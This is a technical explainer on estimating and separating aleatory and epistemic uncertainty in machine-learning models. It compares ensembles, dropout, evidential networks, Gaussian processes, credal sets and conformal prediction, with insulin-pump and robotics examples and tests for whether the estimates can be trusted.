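In case A, the means average 120 and differ from that average by −40, 20, −20, 40 and 0. The squares of these differences add up to 4,000, so their average is 800. The totals in the two cases are almost equal, but most of the first comes from ignorance, while nearly all of the second comes from chance.

The difference affects what the pump's makers should do. With the losses assumed earlier (100 for low glucose under normal dosing, 10 for using the fallback), normal dosing is better when the risk of low glucose is under 10 percent. In case A, the risk of falling below 70 is 25 percent under the model that predicts 80, about 2 percent under the one that predicts 100, and almost zero under the others. The average is 5.5 percent, so the pump doses normally. If one of the five models is right, finding out which would cut the expected loss from 5.5 to 2.5. In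 case B, the five risks are between 9 and 12 percent, and finding out which model is right would cut the expected loss only from 10 to 9.9.

The law is exact, but five trained models are only a small sample of the plausible ones. If their means are normally distributed, a variance estimated from five of them has a typical error of about 70 percent, and ten models only reduce that to nearly 50 percent. If all five models make the same wrong assumption, the epistemic part doesn't include the error it causes.

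### Splitting an entropy

For labels, the corresponding formula uses entropy:

H(p̄) = E[H(p_w)] + I(y; w)

The label is y, and p_w(y) is the probability that the model with parameters w assigns to it. The average of these probabilities over the candidate models is p̄. H is the entropy in bits, H(p) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), summed over all labels, and I(y; w) is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. As in Young's example, the mutual information is the epistemic part of the total entropy H(p̄), and the average of H(p_w) over the candidate models is the aleatory part.

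Suppose two models classify an object as a pedestrian or a cyclist.

| | Both models give 50/50 | One gives 99/1, the other 1/99 |
|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Total uncertainty | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Aleatory part | 1 bit | 0.08 bits |
| Epistemic part | 0 bits | 0.92 bits |

The average prediction is the same in both columns, so software that passes on only the average discards the information needed to tell the columns apart. The perception component has to either calculate the two parts before averaging or pass on every model's output.

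The usual procedure, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman credit to Depeweg and colleagues, calculates the total uncertainty and the aleatory part, then subtracts the second from the first to get the epistemic part. Any error in the aleatory estimate therefore causes an equal and opposite error in the epistemic one. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, warn that many scores labelled epistemic also reflect aleatory noise.

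### Learned noise, ensembles and dropout

The cheapest method estimates only the aleatory part. Developers give the network a second output for the noise variance and train both outputs together. For a bell-shaped error, the training loss for one example is

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ln σ

where y is the recorded value and μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation. A large σ makes an error cheaper through the first term but costs more through the second. If the prediction is off by 30 mg/dL, the loss is 4.7 for σ = 15, 3.9 for σ = 30 and 4.2 for σ = 60. Training therefore pushes σ towards the typical size of the errors for inputs of that kind, such as larger values after meals. For inputs unlike the training data, no recorded errors constrain σ, so it can be small where the prediction is badly wrong.

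An ensemble adds an estimate of the epistemic part. Developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting values, then run all of them on each input. If each network also has a noise output, the law of total variance gives both parts. The method depends on the networks' predictions diverging wherever the data don't determine the answer. Keller and colleagues point out that the networks often converge to similar functions, which makes the epistemic estimate too small. An ensemble of N networks also takes N training runs, N sets of stored parameters and N calculations per input.

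Dropout at run time imitates an ensemble with one network. Many developers already use dropout during training, which means switching off a random selection of units at each step so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. If they keep dropout active during operation and run the same input ten times, they get ten different predictions and can treat the spread as the epistemic part. According to *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), this works even with an existing network, but it often underestimates epistemic uncertainty. The result also depends on the share of units switched off, which the developer chooses rather than estimates from the data.

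### Evidential networks

An evidential network estimates both parts in a single run. For each label k, it outputs a non-negative number eₖ, which developers interpret as the amount of evidence for that label. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (Moayedikia, 2026) uses the standard formulas, in which αₖ = eₖ + 1 and S is the sum of αₖ over all K labels. The predicted probability of label k is αₖ/S, and the "vacuity" K/S measures ignorance.

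With two labels and no evidence for either, both α values are 1 and S is 2, so the prediction is 50/50 and the vacuity is 1. With evidence of 99 for each label, the prediction is still 50/50, but S is 200 and the vacuity is 0.01. The network can thus represent the difference between an unknown object and a familiar but ambiguous one.

It is doubtful that training produces the right amount of evidence. Moayedikia cites a 2022 result by Bengs and colleagues that models with different epistemic estimates can achieve identical training losses, so the loss alone cannot determine which estimate is right. This is because each training example contains one label and no information about how much anyone should know about such cases. Developers add a penalty that reduces the evidence where the data do not support it, and its strength affects the vacuity.

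### What these methods cost on a robot

In *UfM*, Sudhakar, Karaman and Sze (2026) measured how much time and energy these methods use with a network that estimates distances from single camera images. They ran it on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer designed for robots. The distance estimate itself took 27 milliseconds and about 200 millijoules per image, the latter inferred from their measurements. The table shows what each method added. The ensemble and its memory-saving variant had ten members, and dropout used ten runs.

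| Method | Extra energy per image (millijoules) | Extra memory (megabytes) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned noise output | 10 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Evidential network | 30 | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| Dropout at run time | 1,854 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Ensemble with mostly shared parameters | 1,580 | 2 | 0.22 |
| Ensemble | 1,857 | 1,245 | 0.17 |

Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct predictions. Sudhakar and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if the true distance was within 25 percent of it. They tested on 100 indoor video sequences from a different collection than the training images.

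The full ensemble had the lowest error of the five, but it added 252 milliseconds per image, limiting it to fewer than four images a second. Dropout used nearly as much energy as the ensemble and about 185 times as much as the learned noise output alone. Every dropout run also included that output, but its calibration error was no lower than with the output alone, so dropout added almost no benefit for this task.

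Sudhakar and colleagues propose comparing the distances the network predicts for the same region in successive video images, taken from different viewpoints as the camera moves, and adding the disagreement to the learned noise. Each image needs only one run of the network. The method used 61 millijoules and 0.04 megabytes, and its calibration error was 0.13, lower than the ensemble's. It assumes a static scene and a known camera position. If the network predicts the same wrong distance from every viewpoint, the disagreement is zero. The method also does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because both changing light and epistemic uncertainty can make predictions differ between views.

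Ensembles can be too large for much smaller devices. *TCUQ* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2025) tested uncertainty methods on two microcontrollers, the kind of chip found in battery-powered sensors. On the smaller chip, which has tens of kilobytes of working memory, an ensemble for recognising small colour pictures did not fit, and the researchers left out dropout as impractical. Their alternative stores the last 16 or 20 steps and calculates a score from how much the network's predictions and internal features have changed. It needs one run per input, but its single score does not separate aleatory from epistemic uncertainty.

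### Gaussian processes and distance from the training data

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions. The developer chooses a formula, called a kernel, for how closely the outcomes of two cases should be related given how similar their inputs are. The data then narrow the range of plausible functions near the recorded cases and leave it wide elsewhere. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the variance of a prediction for a new case x:

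σ² = k(x, x) + σₑ² − k(x, X) [K + σₑ²I]⁻¹ k(X, x)

The first term, k(x, x), is the variance before any data, and σₑ² is the variance of the noise in a single outcome. X is the set of recorded inputs, and k(x, X) lists the covariance of the new case with each of them. K is the table of covariances among the recorded cases, and I is a table of the same size with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The last term is the variance that the data remove. The aleatory part is σₑ², and the rest is epistemic.

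Suppose the variance before any data is 900, the noise variance is 225 and there is one record. If the new case has the same inputs as the record, the record reduces the epistemic part by 900²/(900 + 225) = 720, to 180. If the inputs are less alike and the covariance is only 450, the epistemic part falls by 180, to 720. Far from the record, it stays at 900.

For a fixed kernel, the formula contains the recorded inputs but not the outcomes, so a designer can calculate, before taking a measurement, how much it would reduce the uncertainty. For the same reason, a surprising outcome does not raise the variance unless the developers revise the kernel. The choice of kernel also matters because a kernel that assigns high similarity to rest and hard exercise will give a small epistemic part during exercise even if all the records come from rest. Exact calculation with ten times as many records takes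 about a thousand times as much computing.

Keller and colleagues apply the same formula to a large robot-control network, which turns camera images, a written instruction and the robot's position into movements. They leave the network unchanged and use its internal representation of each input, a list of numbers it calculates on the way to its output. They store these lists for up to about 10,000 observations from the training demonstrations. At run time, the formula gives a score near 1 if a new input's list is far from all the stored ones and near 0 if it is close to some of them.

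In simulated household tasks, this score worked about as well as the disagreement between two separately trained networks for identifying tasks with a high failure rate, choosing new demonstrations to collect and deciding when to hand over to a stronger network. It was also up to about 50 times faster to calculate. Separate scores for the camera, the instruction and the robot's position can show which input is unfamiliar.

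Such scores can miss an unfamiliar object if the network represents it by nearly the same numbers as a familiar one, because the distance between them is then small. Keller and colleagues also stress that unfamiliarity does not imply failure. A robot may handle a cup of a new colour well, for example. Their benchmark mainly tested whether a score could recognise tasks with few demonstrations. It was a weak test of whether a score could rank situations within one task, because random variation in execution hid the differences between them.

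For classification, a rule based partly on distance can separate the two kinds of uncertainty directly. Hüllermeier and Waegeman describe a method by Hechtlinger and colleagues that estimates how densely each label's training examples cover the region around a new input. If only one label has enough examples nearby, the method returns that label. If several do, it returns all of them, because the classes overlap there and the uncertainty is aleatory. If none does, it returns an empty set, and the uncertainty is epistemic. Developers still have to decide how many examples are enough, and estimating densities reliably takes a lot of data.

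A distance score works better than an ensemble for Young's two-region example because it shows that an input lies in a region without training data even when all the ensemble's members agree there. The score cannot show whether the answer in that region is in doubt.

### Sets of probability distributions

Some researchers think the methods above use the wrong kind of mathematics. Manchingal, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models*, argue that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about the coin both give heads a probability of one half. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that a uniform distribution, the usual way to represent ignorance, depends on how one describes the quantity. Suppose a cube's side is between 1 and 3 centimetres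 and nothing else is known. If all lengths are equally likely, the chance that the side is under 2 centimetres is 50 percent. If all volumes between 1 and 27 cubic centimetres are equally likely, the chance of the same event, a volume under 8 cubic centimetres, is 7/26, or 27 percent.

The proposed alternative is a credal set, a set of probability distributions. It gives an event a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. These are the smallest and largest probabilities that the distributions in the set assign to the event. For a coin landing heads, the range from 0 to 1 represents complete ignorance, and the single value 0.5 represents knowledge that the coin is fair.

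*Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood* (2025) constructs such sets from data by keeping every model whose likelihood on the training data is at least a chosen fraction of the best-fitting model's. With a fraction of 0.15, five heads in ten tosses leave a range of 0.22 to 0.78 for the probability of heads, and 50 heads in 100 tosses narrow the range to 0.40 to 0.60. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) explains that lowering the fraction towards 0 widens the set until it contains every distribution, while raising it to 1 leaves only the best fit.

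Manchingal (2025) developed another method, the random-set network, in *Epistemic Deep Learning*. The network can assign belief to a group of labels, such as "bicycle or motorcycle", as well as to single labels, so it doesn't have to divide belief between labels when the evidence can't distinguish them. Ten labels form 1,013 groups of two or more, so the network uses only a selected few.

Using a credal set instead of an average can change a decision. In case A of the glucose example, the five models give risks of a low from almost 0 to 25 percent. Their average is 5.5 percent, which favours normal dosing. A designer who guards against the worst distribution in the set would use 25 percent and switch to the fallback. In case B, the risks range only from 9 to 12 percent, so the average and the worst case lead to the same choice.

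Bayesians can answer the coin argument by representing ignorance as a distribution over the coin's possible biases, which is spread out for the unknown coin and concentrated at one half for the fair one. Ten heads in a row then raise the probability of another head from 1/2 to 11/12 for a coin whose bias was initially equally likely to be anything, but leave it at 1/2 for the coin known to be fair. The coin argument is therefore an objection to reporting only the average prediction, and the two formulas above avoid this problem.

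The cube argument is harder to answer, because the distribution over biases or lengths is a choice. Manchingal and colleagues object that this choice can influence the results for a long time when data are scarce, and that models with distributions over distributions take a lot of computation. But credal sets also require assumptions. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report an argument by Lassiter that a set containing every possible starting distribution can never learn from data, because it includes distributions too extreme for any evidence to change. The likelihood method avoids this by excluding models that fit badly, but someone has to choose the fraction of 0.15. For a pump or a car, a reasonable compromise is to vary the starting assumptions and see whether the decision changes.

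The experimental evidence for credal methods is promising but limited. Manchingal and colleagues report that four set-based methods distinguished unfamiliar images from familiar ones better than four rivals, including an ensemble, and balanced accuracy and calibration better. One of the set-based methods was Manchingal's own random-set network, and the comparison used standard image collections, not a system in operation. A set is useful only if it contains the true distribution. *A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) offers a statistical test for sets of predictors. If a set fails, one can be confident that the true distribution lies outside it.

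### Bounding the total without dividing it

Conformal prediction, which Hoarau and colleagues used to produce sets of labels, does not estimate the two parts at all. For a number such as glucose, it produces a range instead of a set. The usual version has four steps:

1. Set aside some labelled cases that the model has not trained on.
2. Calculate the size of the model's error in each of them.
3. For a target rate of 90 percent, sort the errors and take the one at position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, where n is the number of cases.
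4. Add and subtract that error from every new prediction.

With 99 cases, use of the 90th smallest error gives the range. If that error is 41 mg/dL and the pump predicts 110, the range is 69 to 151. This works because, if the new case is like the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 percent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

This reasoning works for any model and any shape of error, though a poor model gets wider ranges. The sorted errors include those due to ignorance, as long as such errors occur at the same rate in the calibration cases as in operation, although Manchingal and colleagues criticise conformal prediction for capturing mainly aleatory uncertainty. The ranges don't show which kind of uncertainty made them wide, so they don't help in choosing between more data and a better sensor.

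The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A change in season, patient or sensor can break this. Sudhakar and colleagues did not use conformal prediction for their robot because neighbouring video images are similar and the developers have no labelled images from where the robot will work. Moayedikia mentions an adaptive version by Gibbs and Candès that handles changing conditions by adjusting the threshold as outcomes arrive. A pump could use it because its sensor measures the outcome half an hour after each prediction.

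Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only the average over all cases. If 20 percent of a wearer's half-hours include exercise, ranges that contain the outcome 95 percent of the time at rest but only 70 percent of the time during exercise still reach 90 percent overall. No method can guarantee the rate for every individual input without strong assumptions about the data, but some methods can guarantee it within groups that the designer defines in advance.

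Lamaakal and colleagues also describe their microcontroller method as conformal, but its assurance is weaker. The threshold is continually adjusted to the device's recent scores, without labels, so it roughly controls how often the device withholds a prediction, not how often its predictions are wrong. If fog lasts for hours, the threshold rises with the scores, and the device goes back to accepting most foggy images.

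### When a sensor drops out

Moayedikia applies grouping to missing sensors. A single threshold can be wrong when a camera or microphone fails, because errors are usually larger with less information. The proposed system groups the calibration cases by which inputs are present and calculates a separate threshold for each combination. At run time, it uses the threshold for the inputs it has.

One test paired pictures of handwritten digits with recordings of spoken ones and aimed for 90 percent coverage. A comparison system with a single threshold covered 89.3 percent of cases when both inputs were present, but only 66.7 percent when one was missing. With separate thresholds, the second figure was 88.9 percent and the first was unchanged. In two tests with text, sound and video, the single threshold exceeded the target, covering 94 and 95 percent of the cases with missing inputs, so its sets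 of labels were larger than necessary.

The comparison probably overstates the benefit of separate thresholds. In the digit test, the single-threshold system covered only 74 percent of all cases. It would have covered about 90 percent if its threshold had been calibrated on the same mixture of complete and incomplete inputs as the test cases, so the calibration cases apparently did not match them. Separate thresholds are still useful because even a well-matched single threshold could cover too few cases for one combination and too many for another.

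The sets that achieved reliable coverage were larger, containing on average 5.65 of the ten digits, compared with 1.79 for the single threshold. A set that includes more than half of all possible answers correctly reflects the uncertainty caused by a missing input, but a controller can do little with it except switch to a fallback. Moayedikia's system also reports the vacuity of each input, which was 0.19 with both inputs, 0.24 with only the picture, and 0.37 with only the sound. These values suggest which sensor would be most worth restoring, though Moayedikia cautions that restoring it does not guarantee a smaller set in a particular case.

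Each combination of available sensors needs about 100 calibration cases for a stable threshold. Three sensors have seven possible combinations and five have 31, so they need about 700 and 3,100 cases respectively. The cases must also contain realistic dropouts, whereas Moayedikia's experiments removed inputs at random. If a glucose sensor tends to fail when glucose is low, thresholds calibrated on data with randomly deleted readings will lose their guarantee, and developers will need recordings of real failures together with independent blood tests.

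### Choosing a method

The methods can work together. A pump could use a learned noise output to set its ordinary margin, a distance score to detect unfamiliar conditions, and conformal prediction to check the size of the total uncertainty.

| Need | Method | Main assumption | Cost during operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A margin that varies with the noise | Learned noise output | New inputs resemble the training data | Very low |
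| Both parts, with power and memory to spare | Ensemble with noise outputs | Members differ wherever the data leave the answer open | One run and one stored network per member |
| Both parts from an existing network trained with dropout | Dropout at run time | Random switching represents the plausible models | Several runs, little memory |
| Both parts from a small data set | Gaussian process | The kernel describes similarity correctly | Rises steeply with the number of records |
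| A rough estimate of both parts in one run | Evidential network | The training penalty sets the right amount of evidence | Low |
| A warning about unfamiliar inputs | Distance from the training data | The internal representation keeps unfamiliar inputs apart | Low compared with an ensemble |
| A range of risks for a cautious decision | Credal set | The set contains the true distribution | Depends on how developers construct it |
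| A range with a guaranteed average success rate | Conformal prediction | Calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable | Very low |
| The same guarantee when sensors drop out | Conformal prediction with a threshold for each combination of sensors | Exchangeability within each combination | Very low, but about 100 calibration cases per combination |

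## How to test whether the estimates can be trusted

Every estimation method depends on an assumption that may be false. For example, an ensemble's estimates depend on its members disagreeing wherever the data don't determine the answer. Whoever approves a system should therefore test its estimates before relying on them.

Estimates of total uncertainty are easy to test. If an insulin pump predicts ranges that should contain the later glucose level 90 percent of the time, an assessor can count how often the readings fall inside them. But the readings don't show how much of a range's width comes from aleatory uncertainty and how much from epistemic uncertainty. A component could report all its epistemic uncertainty as aleatory and still produce ranges of exactly the right width.

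An assessor can deliberately change either aleatory or epistemic uncertainty and watch both estimates. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) requires each estimate to follow its own kind of uncertainty and to stay level when only the other kind changes. Both requirements are necessary, because a component that reported total uncertainty as both estimates would still meet the first, since the total rises whenever either kind rises.

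### Five tests

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Add known noise to the recorded outcomes and retrain | The aleatory estimate rises by the variance of the noise, and the epistemic estimate hardly moves |
| Withhold a region of the training data and retrain | The epistemic estimate rises in that region and hardly moves elsewhere |
| Train on more data of the same kind | The epistemic estimate falls if the uncertainty is sample-reducible, and the aleatory estimate stays level |
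| Remove inputs during operation | The total rises along with the error |
| Correlate the estimates with each other and with the error | Errors are larger on average where the total is larger, and the two parts correlate no more than the true uncertainties do |

**Adding noise.** Suppose the pump's outcomes have a noise variance of 225, and the assessor adds random errors with a standard deviation of 10 mg/dL to the outcomes in the training records. The aleatory estimate should rise by 100, to 325. The epistemic estimate should rise very slightly, because noisier records determine the parameters less precisely. The variance of an average of 100 records, for example, rises from 2.25 to 3.25. De Jong and colleagues warn that some ways of adding noise also add epistemic uncertainty. The noise should go in the outcomes rather than the inputs, because distorted inputs may be unlike anything in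 the training data.

The assessor could withhold a region of the data by deleting every record of exercise, then retrain the pump's model and ask for predictions during exercise. The *Noisy Sine* benchmark, which *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* describes, combines this test with known noise. The range of its single input includes dense regions with a noise level of 0.05, regions with half as many examples and a noise level of 0.25, and gaps with no data. An assessor can compare the aleatory estimate directly with the known noise, but can compare the epistemic estimate only with the sparsity of the data. A pass therefore shows that the epistemic estimate rises where data are sparse, but not that it has the right size. The aleatory estimate deserves little trust inside a gap, because Valdenegro-Toro and Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric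 and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found such estimates unreliable for out-of-distribution inputs.

One test is whether the epistemic estimate falls as training data is added. Models trained on small subsets need more passes through their data, or the assessor may mistake the effect of short training for the effect of scarce data. A clear fall in the estimate is informative, but a level curve is ambiguous. Young turned this into a statistical test for simulated problems where one can calculate the true epistemic uncertainty. The test detected a fall in all ten runs where more data could help, and in none of the ten where it could not.

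**Removing inputs.** The assessor should remove inputs the way the running system will lose them, and replace them with whatever its software would substitute. Which estimate should rise depends on the training data. If the data contained similar gaps, the model could learn how outcomes vary without the missing input. That variation is aleatory relative to the remaining inputs, so the aleatory estimate should rise. If the data contained no such gaps, the epistemic estimate should rise, because the model wasn't trained on inputs like these.

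An assessor can check whether estimated uncertainty correlates with error, but even perfect estimates predict the size of individual errors poorly. Suppose half the pump's predictions have a standard deviation of 15 and half have 30, and the pump correctly reports which applies to each prediction. If the assessor picks one prediction of each kind, the more uncertain one has the larger error only about 70 percent of the time, because a wide distribution still produces many small errors. It is better to group the predictions by reported standard deviation and compare the average squared errors, which should be near 225 in the first group and near 900 in the second.

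All the tests need cases that differ from the training data in the same ways that cases in operation will. *Repeated-Measure Leakage, Distribution Shift, and Reliability under Partial Observation* (Subramanian, 2026) shows this with models that predict the forces under people's feet as they walk. A recurrent network, which processes a signal step by step, had an error of 0.12 (as a fraction of the signal's variance) when tested on other moments from the recordings used to train it, and 0.20 when tested on people who were not in the training data.

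### Results of the noise and data tests

De Jong and colleagues ran both tests on two collections of small images, a set of wine measurements and recordings of brain signals. For the data test, they trained on seven amounts of data, from 1 to 100 percent. For the noise test, they swapped the labels of a random share of the examples, from none to all. They combined four correlations into one error score, which is 0 when the two kinds of uncertainty are perfectly separated. By the score's formula, a component that reported its total uncertainty as both aleatory and epistemic would score 0.5.

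The researchers tried four ways of obtaining several predictions per input, including dropout and ensembles. With the entropy formula, the average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.46. With a learned noise output, they ranged from 0.51 to 0.73, which is no better than reporting total uncertainty as both estimates. The entropy formula's estimates generally tracked the kind of uncertainty they were meant to measure, but also changed with the other kind. On the small colour pictures, for example, the aleatory estimate usually rose as the training data grew, when it should have stayed level.

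An ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, gave a better epistemic estimate. The estimate had a correlation of 0.97 with errors caused by scarce data and 0.02 with errors caused by wrong labels, close to the ideal values of 1 and 0. The aleatory estimate correlated almost perfectly with the wrong labels, but nearly as strongly with the amount of data, at 0.95.

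Engineers often save effort by fine-tuning a network already trained on a large general dataset, but this appears to make the separation between aleatory and epistemic uncertainty worse. De Jong and colleagues found that an ensemble of three networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained network had an error score of 0.55, compared with 0.33 for an ensemble trained from scratch. Its epistemic estimates were also very small, perhaps because networks with the same starting point remain similar. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, independently reached the same conclusion in a test with injected label noise. In their experiments, the way a network represented uncertainty about its parameters mattered at least as much as the formula applied to its outputs.

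In *Disentangling Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Ramirez, Alcibar and colleagues (2026) used a neural network to predict the temperature and ageing of the insulation in a power transformer at a floating solar plant. The network's training also penalised departures from the equation for heat flow. The model passed the noise test: when they added measurement noise, the aleatory estimate rose with it and the epistemic estimate stayed stable. That is encouraging, but an epistemic estimate that never changed would also pass, so the assessor also has to withhold or add data to check that the epistemic estimate responds.

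Some estimates never change. Valdenegro-Toro and Mori found that one method, Flipout, could produce an epistemic estimate of zero, yet Flipout had the best average score of the four methods tested by de Jong and colleagues. A method's results on another task are therefore a poor substitute for testing it on the task at hand, and de Jong and colleagues say that separated estimates "are not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box". Their tests also measure averages over whole data sets, whereas a pump has to act on one prediction at a time.

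### Scores that rise and fall together

Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) published the first large comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*. They rebuilt 19 methods and tested 18 on ImageNet and all 19 on the smaller CIFAR-10 dataset, repeating each run with five random seeds. Twelve methods produce a spread of predictions that a formula can divide into two parts.

For these twelve, the rank correlation between the aleatory and epistemic scores, which is 1 if both put the images in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated, ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve. An engineer who sorted images by epistemic uncertainty to find the ones worth learning from would have got nearly the same list by sorting them by aleatory uncertainty.

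Some of this correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous photographs are also rarer in ImageNet, which makes models' epistemic uncertainty about them higher. To estimate how much, Mucsányi and colleagues treated disagreement among the people who labelled an image as its true aleatory uncertainty. The correlation between this disagreement and the models' epistemic estimates was at most 0.45.

They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the uncertainty of an ordinary network and the Mahalanobis score, which measures distance from the training data. The Mahalanobis score was the best at recognising artificially corrupted images and had no correlation with human disagreement, as one would want from an epistemic score. But it was the only method tuned on that type and strength of corruption, and its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one step stronger. Another score that uses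 the density of internal representations was the worst at recognising corrupted images.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, De Jong and colleagues object to using correlation as a test at all. If difficult images are both noisy and unfamiliar, two correct estimates must correlate, so a high correlation can be a sign of good estimates. The allowance of 0.45 partly answers this objection, but it is calculated from the models' own estimates. De Jong and colleagues also suggest that pretraining explains some of the ImageNet result. It can't explain all of it, because the correlations were even higher on CIFAR-10, where they say the networks were trained from scratch.

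A low correlation between the aleatory and epistemic estimates does not show that the method separates them correctly, because random numbers used in place of the epistemic estimate would also be uncorrelated with the aleatory one. A high correlation is best treated as a reason to run the noise and data tests, which can distinguish shared causes in the data from a failure of the method.

The entropy formula can also understate epistemic uncertainty when the aleatory part is large, because the total has a maximum. With two labels, the total cannot exceed 1 bit. If an image is so blurred that the aleatory part is 0.9 bits, the epistemic part can be at most 0.1 bits, even if the model has never encountered that type of object.

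### Why ensembles can agree without knowing

Disagreement within an ensemble can disappear while the ignorance remains. Young tested this on the noisy two-region example, in which labels in region B match a hidden switch 90 percent of the time and all the available data come from region A. The true epistemic part is 0.53 bits, or 0.368 nats, the unit Young uses. In ten repeated runs with ensembles of eight small networks, the disagreement averaged 0.231 nats after ten training steps. After 30,000 steps it was 0.00035 nats, about a thousandth of the true value, which had not changed.

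The training objective causes this. The networks learn to make the best prediction over many possible cases, each with its own switch. The data from region A contain no information about the switch's position, so the best prediction for region B is 50/50, which gives a loss of 1 bit per label. A network that predicted 90/10, as if the switch were in one known position, would lose 0.15 bits on each label it favored and 3.3 bits on each label it didn't, or 1.7 bits on average. Every network that trains for long enough therefore arrives at 50/50. An ensemble that faithfully represented the uncertainty about the switch would have half its members predict 90/10 and the other half 10/90, but training eliminates both predictions.

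Once all the members predict 50/50, the entropy formula counts the whole bit as aleatory. The true aleatory part is 0.47 bits.

A calibration check misses the failure because it compares predicted probabilities with observed frequencies. The networks predict 50 percent in region B, and over many cases half the labels there turn out that way, so they pass. Recalibrating the total uncertainty doesn't help, because the total is already correct.

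The disagreement of 0.231 early in training was no more meaningful, since it came from the networks' random starting values. Young also analysed models with so many parameters that many different settings fit the training data perfectly. Each such model keeps part of its starting values, so the disagreement depends on how widely the engineer scattered them. Doubling the scatter quadruples the variance. In simulations with 60 parameters and 20 data points, ensembles of 256 linear models followed this rule closely. Their variance was right only where the scatter matched the true spread of plausible parameters.

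Young expects practical ensembles to fall between these two extremes. In the data test by de Jong and colleagues, ensembles did become more uncertain when they had less data, so disagreement can be informative. Treating agreement as evidence of knowledge is dangerous, especially in regions the training data do not cover. A possible fix, which Young attributes to earlier work by Osband and colleagues, is to draw the starting values from a distribution that represents the designer's prior beliefs and to keep training anchored to them.

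### Less information and less reported uncertainty

Removing inputs exposed a failure in the walking study. Subramanian used recordings from 165 people, each with 18 channels of force measurements. The networks received 1.28 seconds of signal and predicted the next third of a second. Subramanian then hid half of the time points and replaced them with the average from the training data, which is how many real systems fill gaps.

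The recurrent network's error tripled, from 0.196 to 0.584, and the uncertainty estimated by dropout fell. The same happened with a transformer, a different type of network:

| Input to the transformer | Error | Variance estimated by dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.179 | 0.0295 |
| Half of the time points hidden | 0.608 | 0.0136 |
| Half of the channels removed | 0.652 | 0.0119 |

A plausible explanation is that the average produces a flat signal, and the network's response to it changes little whichever units dropout switches off. A pump that used such a score to trigger its fallback would be least likely to switch over when a sensor gap had made its predictions worst.

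The uncertainty estimates were weak even with complete inputs. Within each person's data, their rank correlation with the error averaged 0.12 for the recurrent network and 0.08 for the transformer. Rejecting roughly the more uncertain half of the predictions lowered the recurrent network's error only from 0.200 to 0.183 and slightly raised the transformer's. Subramanian tested only dropout, with eight runs per input, and created the gaps artificially. An ensemble might have done better. But the test takes few resources, and any system that fills gaps with averages can fail in the same way.

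### Errors that all the models share

Comparing models with one another cannot reveal an error that they all make. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, base their criticism on a standard result in statistics:

average squared error = noise variance + bias² + variance of the predictions

Bias is the difference between the models' average prediction and the true average outcome. It comes from a lack of knowledge about the process, so it is part of epistemic uncertainty. But disagreement among the models doesn't capture bias, because it measures only how much their predictions vary around their own average.

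The bias also turns up in the wrong place. Suppose that during hard exercise the wearer's glucose averages 80 with a noise variance of 225. Five models all predict about 110, and their predictions have a variance of 2. The models' noise outputs learn the typical squared error in such cases, which includes the bias of 30:

| Part | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Aleatory variance | 225 | 225 + 30² = 1,125 |
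| Epistemic variance | 30² + 2 = 902 | 2 |

A better model would remove most of the error, but the designer would conclude that glucose is erratic during exercise and that more knowledge would not help. Checking the total uncertainty would not reveal this mistake, because the total is correct.

Jiménez and colleagues accept that sufficiently flexible networks avoid errors from a wrong model shape, but they identify regularisation as another source of bias. It keeps a network from fitting the noise in a limited data set, but it also smooths away real detail. In a simulation, the true curve oscillated rapidly with almost no noise on the left and ran smoothly with a lot of noise on the right. An ensemble smoothed over the oscillations, treated them as noise, and gave a low estimate of epistemic uncertainty where its predictions were least accurate.

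Jiménez and colleagues note that an ensemble also captures only part of the variance. Its members learn from the same data and differ only in the random elements of training, so their spread leaves out how the predictions would have changed with different training data. To measure this, they drew 20 separate data sets from a simulated process and trained ten networks on each. The predictions of those 200 networks varied more than those of an ordinary ensemble of ten. Training each member on a random resample of the data narrowed the gap but didn't close it. For real data, an assessor can split the records into separate portions and train several models on each, though every model then has less to learn from.

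Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) tested this criticism on a larger scale in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*. They took the inputs from 13 real data sets and simulated the outcomes with known random processes, so they could calculate which relations between inputs and outcomes remained plausible given the data. They define the epistemic part as the variance across those plausible relations plus the squared distance between their average and the model's prediction. If the plausible averages for a wearer are 70, 80 and 90, equally likely, their variance is about 67. The epistemic part is then 67 for a model that predicts 80 and 67 + 20² = 467 for one that predicts 100.

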